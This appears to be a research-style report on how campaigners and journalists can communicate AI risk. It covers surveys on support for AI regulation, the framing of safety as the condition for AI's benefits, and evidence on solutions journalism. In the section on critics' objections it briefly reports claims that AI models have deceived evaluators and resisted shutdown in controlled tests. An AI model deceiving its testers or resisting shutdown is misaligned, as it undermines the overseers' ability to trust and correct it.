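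Even among the general public, far fewer people object to AI itself than want rules for it. In the Wisconsin survey, 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. This suggests that relatively few people oppose AI outright, though thinking it wrong to create AI is not the same as wanting to ban it.

A hopeful message is riskier for a group that wants a moratorium than for one that wants safety tests, because a pause would delay what excited people are looking forward to, whereas many tests could run while development continued. This fits Roniger's experiment, in which people who felt more hope were less likely to support a six-month pause.

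Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented regulations. A proposal's chance of being chosen was about 12 percentage points higher if it aimed to protect people from AI's harms than if it aimed to promote innovation. Among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, that preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of those advantages, but the preference for having government rather than technology firms write the rules was 8.6 points stronger. Campaigners who bring a hopeful message to such people, including officials and executives, may have to argue harder for safety, but this audience already tends to think that the government should write the rules.

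## Presenting safety as the condition for AI's benefits

Officials and executives who care most about innovation may still support safety rules if they think AI's benefits depend on them. Campaigners can make that case with the precondition frame, which presents safety measures as necessary for AI's benefits rather than as a sacrifice. For example, "Test AI systems before release, or we may never get the cures" uses the frame, while "Test AI systems before release, even if the cures take longer" presents the same tests as a sacrifice.

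The frame might also let campaigners talk about cures without giving people a reason to want fewer rules on AI, as good news alone could.

### Four versions of the argument

The simplest version of this argument is that a catastrophe would destroy AI's benefits along with much else. Amodei uses this argument in "Machines of Loving Grace" when he presents the risks as the only obstacle to a good future.

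Another version of this argument is that people won't use AI they don't trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Almost Twice as Many Britons See AI as a Risk* calls building trust "an urgent priority if we want to bring the benefits of AI to Britain". Its *What the UK Thinks About AI* links people's comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security, explanations of AI's decisions and human oversight. According to The Independent, 38% of the 3,727 British adults in the institute's survey named distrust of AI's outputs as the main obstacle to using it. But someone who doubts a chatbot's answers wants accuracy, and a plan to prevent catastrophe probably wouldn't change their mind.

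Companies also like to know the rules before they invest, so clear and lasting regulation could help them build and sell AI. The UK government writes in its roadmap for firms that independently check AI systems that business confidence will be "critical to seize the opportunities AI presents". OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a durable federal framework that builds on state safety laws. OpenAI presents this as a way to govern increasingly capable systems, but a single national framework could also spare the company having to follow different rules in each state.

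The most ambitious version of this appeal is that people can have AI's benefits without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, which took its present form in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) would stop companies from building AI that is smarter than humans, acts autonomously and can do almost any task. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* asks whether this means giving up the technology's huge promise and answers "a simple no", because people would still build many other kinds of AI. The campaign of the same name, which also ran the creative contest, promises AI's benefits "without the unacceptable risk".

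Aguirre's argument depends on how much of the benefit limited AI can deliver. Amodei's forecast of rapid progress in biology relies on what he calls powerful AI, roughly the kind Aguirre would not build. If scientists with good tools can make discoveries nearly as fast, Aguirre's plan gives up little. If the speed comes mainly from AI working by itself, his plan would delay cures, and safety would involve a tradeoff.

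| Version | What "safety" means | It would be wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Preventing mass death or loss of control | The measures would not prevent a catastrophe, or none was likely |
| Trust | Accurate, private services with human oversight | People used AI they distrusted |
| Market | Clear rules that last | Firms invested just as much without them |
| Limited AI | Not building autonomous, general AI that is smarter than humans | The largest benefits required such AI |

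Speakers can switch between versions of this claim without noticing, but evidence for one version doesn't support the others. For example, a survey showing that patients want human oversight of AI diagnosis isn't evidence about whether companies can control superintelligence.

### Why "no safety, no benefits" can reassure people

"No safety, no benefits" means that safety is necessary for the benefits, not that it is enough to bring them about. Cures, for example, also need experiments, clinical trials and money. But people often infer more from a conditional than it means. A child told "If you don't tidy your room, you won't get ice cream" expects ice cream after tidying. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection.

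Someone who hears the precondition frame may therefore conclude that the benefits will come because safety work exists. That adds a second mistake, which is to assume that any safety work is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work has a 70% chance of succeeding, and that the chance of cures is 80% if it succeeds and zero if it fails. The overall chance of cures is then 56% (0.7 × 0.8). A listener who assumes that existing safety work is enough will put it at 80%, and one who also thinks that safety guarantees cures will put it at 100%.

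A listener who thinks AI's benefits are 100% certain is no longer hoping, in the Penn State researchers' sense, and has no reason to write to a senator. Campaigners can make this less likely by saying that nobody has met the condition for those benefits yet, for example, "We will only get these cures if we can control the AI that finds them, and nobody knows how to do that yet."

### Messages about safeguards

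Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that comes close to testing the trust version. The polling firm FocalData surveyed 2,004 British adults in February 2026 for Teneo, a communications consultancy. One group read nothing, and five others each read a different argument in favour of AI. One of the five read a 143-word text acknowledging that many people worry about AI and arguing that "clear rules and strong safeguards" can manage the risks. The text mentioned testing before wide release, human accountability for big decisions and shared international standards.

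Of the people who read it, 63% found it believable and 60% relevant, but support for using more AI in Britain was 45% in both this group and the control group (*p* = 0.976). A public services argument about faster diagnosis and better management of waiting lists in the National Health Service raised support to 56% (*p* = 0.008). That result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five messages.

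With about 330 people in each group, the true effect of the safeguards message could be as much as 8 points in either direction. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that telling people about safeguards makes them more willing to adopt AI. Actual safeguards might still help, because people could come to trust AI after years without serious accidents. Teneo didn't ask about support for regulation, and none of the groups read a plain warning.

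The safeguards message may also have given false reassurance by describing a "strong consensus" in Britain for robust regulation and testing. Diffusion.Au's *What the UK public thinks about AI* points out that the Labour government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most advanced AI developers but had still not introduced an AI bill.

Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* tested a message about trusted AI and a warning about runaway AI on the same people. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults, who listened to five recorded messages in random order and moved a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each one. Diffusion.Au's partner in the survey was the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation.

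One of five messages called for Britain to become a leader in trusted AI through innovation and clear rules based on risk. Another called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now to prevent runaway risks. Ten seconds in, the trusted-AI message scored 62.5 and the runaway-risk message 53.9. By the end the gap had narrowed, with scores of 68.7 and 66.1. When people rated the messages again afterwards, the trusted-AI message had the lowest average of the five, at 67.1.

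The change was largest among Alarmed Populists, who rated the trusted AI message 61 and the runaway risks message 77. They make up about a fifth of the public, and nearly all of them worry about AI. Market Optimists, the group most excited about AI, rated the trusted AI message 75. Diffusion faults that message for naming no responsible company or person, no concrete harm and no remedy. A call for an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems averaged 72.7 and appealed to every group. The runaway risks warning did not convince everyone, and one focus group participant called talk of losing control "scaremongering".

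The trusted-AI message only resembles the precondition frame, because it didn't include the claim that benefits depend on safety. Diffusion also measured how persuasive people found the messages, not whether the messages changed their minds. The two can differ widely, as they did for the safeguards message in Teneo's experiment.

A direct experiment would assign people to read nothing, a plain warning, a warning that accepts slower progress in exchange for safety, or the precondition frame. About 1,600 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Researchers should ask participants how likely they think the cures are, as well as whether they support testing or a pause, to find out whether the frame leads people to take the benefits for granted.

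### The billionaire frame

Diffusion also asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose reining in billionaires and 27.1% chose supporting business. Support for reining in billionaires was 90% among people planning to vote for the left-wing Green Party and 55% among those planning to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Diffusion calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between the two parties and recommends using it to argue for AI regulation.

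That recommendation goes beyond the evidence. The question, as quoted in Diffusion's full report, doesn't mention AI, although the *UK AI Compass* website describes the result as support for reining in "the US tech billionaires behind AI". Someone may want to tax billionaires and have no view on testing AI systems. The claim that no other frame bridges the divide also seems too strong, because the independent-regulator message scored about 72 on the dial both overall and among Disengaged Traditionalists, the group most inclined towards Reform. The precondition frame is meant to attract executives by offering a shared benefit, and a campaigner who combined it with the billionaire frame might lose them by making billionaires the opponent.

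### Support for safety when it has a price

The precondition frame seems most useful if people reject safety rules that slow innovation, but American polls suggest that most voters accept such rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, which the institute designed and ran. The report doesn't name a funder. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

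| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
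| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The institute calls these framings, but the questions cover different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't show how much improved wording could raise the score. For instance, the question that scored 71% was about requiring companies to run tests, while the one that scored 59% was about government experts testing models and included a warning about too much government influence over private companies.

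None of the eight used the precondition frame. Five instead presented slower innovation or development as a downside of oversight, and oversight still won each by at least 36 points. Ordinary voters may therefore not need to hear that safety won't slow innovation. The precondition frame may matter more for officials and executives, since people with high incomes and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's study.

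Two other questions in the full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), are relevant to Aguirre's version. In one, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, though this figure is probably inflated because people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers. In the other, 66% chose mandatory safety standards and 21% chose a temporary ban on any AI more powerful than today's. Aguirre's proposal falls between these two options, because it would allow more powerful tools.

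In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports similar results from the polling firm Change Research. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In March 2025, a majority had also supported keeping that lead. Many voters therefore want both. Change Research published the results itself and names no client. It gives no percentages for the preference for stricter rules, so the strength of that preference is hard to judge.

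A British poll that offered a different choice produced a much closer result. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), published by ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, found that 43% wanted to prioritise responsible AI development and 39% technological leadership. "Responsible development" is vaguer than a government review for bioweapons and cyberattacks, so respondents may have had less reason to choose safety.

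Who makes the argument probably matters too. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,690 adults thought regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they mainly protect the public. When an AI company argues that stable rules will bring AI's benefits, many people may therefore assume that the rules would mainly benefit the company.

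### Whether rules made planes and medicines popular

Supporters of the frame often compare AI with aviation and medicines, which are strictly regulated and widely used. The AI Policy Institute used both comparisons in its polling, where 68% preferred formal review similar to that for new drugs and 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, which the question compared to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation. The institute didn't ask the same questions without the comparisons, so we can't tell whether they increased support.

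History gives some support to the argument that a technology needs safety rules to deliver its benefits. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal rules because they believed that aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without them. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and passenger numbers rose steeply in the following years. But Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 also made flying famous, contracts to carry mail gave airlines an income, and manufacturers built larger and more reliable planes, so passenger numbers might have risen without the rules.

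People used medicines before many of the rules existed. In 1937 a liquid form of an antibacterial drug killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs work. Patients had trusted both products. Antibiotics spread mainly because they cured people, though testing may have helped doctors trust later drugs.

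Rules can also delay benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making the average new drug more effective. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

Other technologies show that safety rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. Most American households owned a car before Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966, while many people refuse vaccines that regulators have approved. AI looks more like cars so far. In Diffusion's survey, 60% of British adults had used an AI tool, although 80% didn't trust the government to control AI. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, a highly educated group, 82% had used AI and 81% were concerned about it.

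Regulation may do more to preserve trust than to create it. Accident investigators find out why a plane crashed and airlines fix the fault, so one crash doesn't put people off flying for good. Researchers could look for stronger evidence by comparing similar countries that adopted the same rules at different times and checking whether use grew faster in those that acted first. Even a positive result would provide little evidence about the catastrophe version of the argument.

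### What critics object to

People who want to halt the development of advanced AI can object that the precondition frame takes building it for granted. They can argue that an audience looking forward to the cures will ask only how to make the technology safe, and will see a pause as an obstacle. Roniger's experiment gives this objection some support, because people who felt more hope were less likely to support a pause.

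But the frame can also justify stopping. If the benefits depend on control and nobody knows how to control the most powerful systems, building them now puts the benefits at risk. Soares and Yudkowsky, for example, want a halt partly so that people can reach a good future. This argument answers the objection only if the speaker says clearly that the safety condition has not been met. Aguirre's version answers it for superintelligence, but not for people who would also stop work on more limited AI.

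Industry critics object that the frame exaggerates the present danger. In the AI Policy Institute's summary, they argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise and helping small businesses, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and help China. Supporters of regulation answer that AI models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to build.

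The critics are right that people already benefit from AI systems whose makers have not solved the control problem, so "no safety, no benefits" is false of today's AI. A campaigner could defend a narrower claim, such as "If we lose control of more powerful AI, we could lose the benefits we already have."

The objection about speed and cost is harder to answer. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a minister calls the approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety", but a review that delays a release by six months has a downside even if the delay is justified. Even if safety is necessary overall, an extra test can do more harm than good.

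Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would bring benefits worth 100, spread evenly over 20 years, and that there is a 10% chance of an accident that destroys them all. The expected benefit is 90. A six-month delay for testing would reduce the possible benefits to 97.5. If the tests halve the risk to 5%, the expected benefit rises to 92.6 (0.95 × 97.5). If they only reduce it to 9%, the expected benefit falls to 88.7 (0.91 × 97.5), even though the system is safer. Counting the people an accident might kill would strengthen the case for testing in both scenarios, but because testing could prevent deaths, not because it would secure more benefits.

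Campaigners can admit that safety work may delay some benefits and still keep most of the frame's appeal, for example by saying, "Testing may mean waiting a few months longer for some treatments, but it makes it more likely that we will get them and be alive to use them." The American polls suggest that most voters would accept the wait, at least when they give up nothing by agreeing to it.

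## Solutions journalism and news coverage of AI risk

Solutions journalism reports on how people respond to a problem and how well the response works. For example, a journalist can investigate which dangerous AI systems safety tests catch and which they miss. The journalist can do this without taking a side, whereas a campaigner who admits that the tests may delay some treatments is still arguing for them. Such reporting could give readers grounds for constructive hope, the belief that people can and will act, without relying on the word of a company or campaign group.

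### What counts as a solutions story

The Solutions Journalism Network's *What Is Solutions Journalism?* lists four elements. The network is an American non-profit that promotes the method.

- Response: what people are doing about a social problem, and how it has worked or why it hasn't.
- Insight: what others can learn from the response.
- Evidence: data or first-hand accounts that indicate whether it is effective.
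- Limitations: where it falls short.

In *How do I know it's Solutions Journalism?*, the Solutions Journalism Network asks for all four elements of solutions journalism in every story, at least to some degree. *The role and the risks of solutions journalism for climate reporting* explains that reporters can cover a failed response if it is clear how people could improve it.

Solutions journalism is different from good news. *Why constructive journalism can help engage the audience* quotes David Bornstein, a co-founder of the Solutions Journalism Network, as being "very allergic to positive news". *Journalists’ perceptions of solutions journalism and its place in the field* describes a common misuse, in which reporters focus on do-gooders instead of ideas or methods. A profile of a devoted AI safety researcher is therefore a solutions story only if it also explains the researcher's method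 and whether it works.

Europeans tend to prefer the related term "constructive journalism." The Constructive Institute in Aarhus, Denmark, defines it by a focus on solutions, nuanced coverage and promoting democratic conversation. McIntyre and Lough, in *Reflecting on the state of constructive journalism research*, treat it as an umbrella term that includes solutions journalism, while Mack, Jandura and Maurer (2025), in *The effects of constructive journalism*, treat the two terms as synonyms.

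Most definitions of solutions journalism exclude advocacy. The criteria that Mack and colleagues draw on rule out activism and favouring one solution over another, so PauseAI's page asking readers to write a letter would not qualify. A solutions story is also not a hope appeal in Worthington's sense, because it doesn't ask readers to do anything. It can show readers that a remedy works, but they may have to figure out for themselves what they can do.

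### Effects on feelings and efficacy

Three reviews have counted how often experiments found that such stories did better than conventional ones. In the table, "yes" means that a study found the expected improvement, and "no" means that it found no improvement or a worse result.

| Outcome | McIntyre and Lough, studies to 2020 | Constructive Institute, 2024 | Mack and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
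| Mood | All yes | 13 yes, 1 no | 19 yes, 6 no |
| Self-efficacy | 3 yes, 4 no | 4 yes, 1 no | 4 yes, 3 under some conditions, 2 no |
| Intention to act | Not given | 5 yes, 3 no | 4 yes, 3 under some conditions, 5 no |
| Actual behaviour | 1 yes, 1 mixed, 2 no | 1 yes, 2 no | Not given |

The reviews include many of the same experiments, so their findings aren't independent. They also classify some results differently. Mack and colleagues list a 2019 experiment by the journalism researcher Karen McIntyre as finding no effect on emotions, although its abstract reports that readers felt less negative.

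The best-supported finding is that solutions stories leave readers in a better mood than conventional stories do, but the choice of conventional stories may explain part of the difference. Mack and colleagues point out that some experiments used extremely dramatic articles for comparison, so a solutions story could do better simply by being less upsetting.

The effect on perceived efficacy is less certain. Constructive Institute's *Constructive Journalism Works* (2024) concludes that the effects on self-efficacy are almost all positive, but the institute promotes the method and counted only peer-reviewed studies of adults. That excluded McIntyre's dissertation, which Mack and colleagues list as finding no effect on self-efficacy. *Scaling solutions journalism* (Herrera-Damas and Requejo-Alemán, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found consistent improvements in feelings and perceived efficacy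 but uneven effects on behaviour.

In an experiment with 238 Australians, *The effects of constructive reporting techniques* found that constructive articles improved people's mood but reduced their comprehension, and made no difference to trust. The drop in comprehension is worrying for a subject as technical as AI safety.

### Effects on intentions and behaviour

*Solutions Journalism* (McIntyre, 2019) compared a news story that described an effective solution to a social problem with versions that described an ineffective one or none. Readers of the effective version felt less negative and thought better of the article and the solutions, but their intentions and behaviour did not change. McIntyre's dissertation, *Constructive Journalism* (2015), appears to report the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

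Baden, McIntyre and Homberg (2019), in *The impact of constructive news on affective and behavioural responses*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from two experiments. In the first, 259 people read two uplifting news stories, one about an environmental solution and one about peace, and two bleak ones, about the environment and war. They felt more motivated to donate, live sustainably and voice their opinions after the uplifting pair than after the bleak pair. But the stories differed in many ways besides whether they contained a solution, and the experiment had no neutral story for comparison.

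The second experiment did include a neutral story. In it, 480 Americans each read one of three versions of an article about a charity parking-meter scheme. The researchers varied how uplifting or distressing the characters were, so the experiment tested emotional writing about a response to a problem, not the effect of including a response. Readers of the uplifting version were more willing to share the story, sign a petition or donate than readers of the distressing one, but neither group differed significantly from readers of the neutral version. Baden and colleagues conclude that constructive news would serve society better, but they measured only what people said they would do.

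Other experiments suggest that it matters whether audiences can see a role for themselves. *Solutions journalism can spur climate action, UO study finds* (Okahata, 2025) describes a University of Oregon experiment with more than 400 American adults, in which climate stories about remedies increased willingness to act if readers could see their own part in the solution. German researchers working with the broadcaster WDR showed 480 people television reports with a solution for individuals, a broader "meta-solution" or no solution. The reports with an individual solution improved viewers' feelings the most, while the broader solution gave less clear results. Most remedies for AI catastrophe, such as testing frontier models, are of the broader kind because individual viewers cannot carry them out.

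The mixed results on intentions could still reflect a small real effect. If solutions stories raised intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 100 people per group would have about a 29% chance of finding a significant effect, so about three or four of 12 such experiments would succeed. Mack and colleagues count four clear successes among 12. But journals' preference for positive results could produce the same pattern without any effect, and nobody appears to have pooled the effect sizes to find out.

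There is very little evidence on actual behaviour. The Constructive Institute found only three experiments that checked whether people signed a petition or gave money, and only one found an increase.

### What the news says about AI

The evidence for the common criticism that journalists hype AI depends on which outlets researchers study. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. It found a mostly cautious tone and more attention to current uses than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it. The articles predate ChatGPT, which greatly increased coverage of AI.

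Newer coverage of AI in business is more positive. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, rated the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. The share of negative articles was 34% in national news outlets and 11% in trade publications. Articles about regulation, the theme closest to a remedy for AI's dangers, tended to be negative. Only 27 articles were mainly about companies that made little or no use of AI, and 78% of those were negative. One of them, in the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, was about a businessman who had stopped using AI in his company.

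*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analysed news from 27 countries and found that existential risk ranked fifth in coverage among six categories of AI risk, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks. It also reports that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasise different risks.

*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, also found less hype than critics had assumed. But the coverage often presented AI's advance as inevitable, though with an uncertain outcome. That leaves little room for stories about people changing AI's course.

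### A hope gap for AI?

American news about climate change has focused more on harms than on possible solutions, a pattern known as the "hope gap". *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues* suggests that this helps explain why many people feel helpless about the climate. The link is plausible but hard to establish from coverage alone, because people may feel helpless for other reasons.

AI coverage may have a different gap, a shortage of reporting on how people will prevent a catastrophe. In the Danish articles, good news outnumbered bad news, but much of the good news was about what companies hoped to gain from AI. A reader could see many articles about AI's promise and its dangers without learning what an AI testing institute does.

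No published study appears to have counted how many articles about catastrophic AI risk mention any response to it, so the idea that AI coverage has a hope gap is still a guess. Researchers could check without much difficulty by taking a random sample of about 385 such articles, enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, and recording whether each one mentions a response, evidence that it works and its limitations.

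### Checking what became of the promises

Reporters can already cover many responses to AI risk, including incident databases, safety laws such as California's SB 53, government testing and companies' private exercises to prepare for a catastrophe. Much of the coverage reports only the announcement. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes a March 2026 conference where a panellist said that journalists publish many stories in which people claim things will happen, but don't often check whether they did. Checking matters because companies can abandon their commitments, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause unilaterally.

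Vestergaard and colleagues offer reporters a useful set of questions about any AI solution:

- What problem is it trying to solve, and how serious and well documented is that problem?
- Whom does it help, and whom might it harm?
- Can others copy it?

They also advise reporters to interview more employees, customers, unions, lawyers and authorities because, in their impression, most sources are executives and enthusiasts with a motive to promote AI. They wrote their questions for business stories, but a reporter could ask the same questions about a company's safety tests.

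The Global Investigative Journalism Network and the Pulitzer Center, which supports reporting projects, have published an *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*. The network also advertised a webinar in June 2026 on investigating how AI harms people. Both are mainly about exposing harm, and journalists seem to lack guidance on covering remedies for catastrophic risk.

### One response, four criteria

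The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. The table shows what a reporter could say about the monitor under each criterion and what they would still need to find out.

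| Criterion | What the reporter could say | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The monitor gathers scattered reports in one place | Which regulators or companies use it |
| Evidence | It shows which themes receive a growing share of coverage | Whether anyone prevented a harm because of it |
| Insight | Governments can look for patterns without waiting for companies to disclose incidents | Whether confidential reports from companies would reveal more |
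| Limitations | Incidents that no journalist covers are missing | How many incidents that is |

If 100 of 1,000 reports concern privacy one year and 120 of 2,000 do the next, privacy's share falls from 10% to 6% even though the number of privacy reports rises by a fifth. A headline saying that privacy problems are declining would be wrong. So would a claim that the monitor has made AI safer, unless the reporter could find someone who acted on its findings.

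### Why AI catastrophe is a hard subject for solutions journalism

Evidence is the hardest criterion to meet, because no AI catastrophe has happened. An aviation reporter can compare crash rates before and after a new rule. Even ten years without an AI catastrophe would tell us little. If the risk were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all ten years safely (0.74^10), so such a record could not confidently rule out an annual risk nearly that high.

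Reporters can look for less direct evidence, such as whether testers have tried their methods on AI systems with deliberately planted faults, and how many of the faults they found. They can also follow up on near misses, such as the Hugging Face incident, to see whether the fix has held. These results would show whether a safeguard works on known problems, but a more capable system might fail in ways these checks did not cover.

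AI companies run many of the safeguards and decide how much outsiders can see. If Vicsek and colleagues' finding about tools also applies to safety measures, a story that quotes only a company's own safety team will probably sound too favourable. Reporters can reduce this problem by interviewing outside testers and asking what the company refused to show them.

Even accurate reporting can reassure people too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten new AI systems is dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Among 100 systems, six fail and 94 pass, including four dangerous ones. A system that passes still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%, but someone who reads only the headline "AI system passes safety test" may think the danger is gone.

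Defenders of solutions journalism can reply that a proper story would report the 4%, because limitations are one of the method's four required elements. This is a good answer to the charge of propaganda, but a less convincing one to the worry about complacency, because people may skim the limitations or read only the headline. Reporters could put the main limitation in the headline, for example "Safety test misses four in ten dangerous AI systems".

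That honesty may reduce the emotional benefit. In McIntyre's experiment, only reading about an effective solution improved people's feelings, and a story about an unproven AI safeguard may affect readers more like the story about an ineffective one. It might leave them no more hopeful than an ordinary news report would, but they would know what the safeguard can do and what to ask of the people running it.
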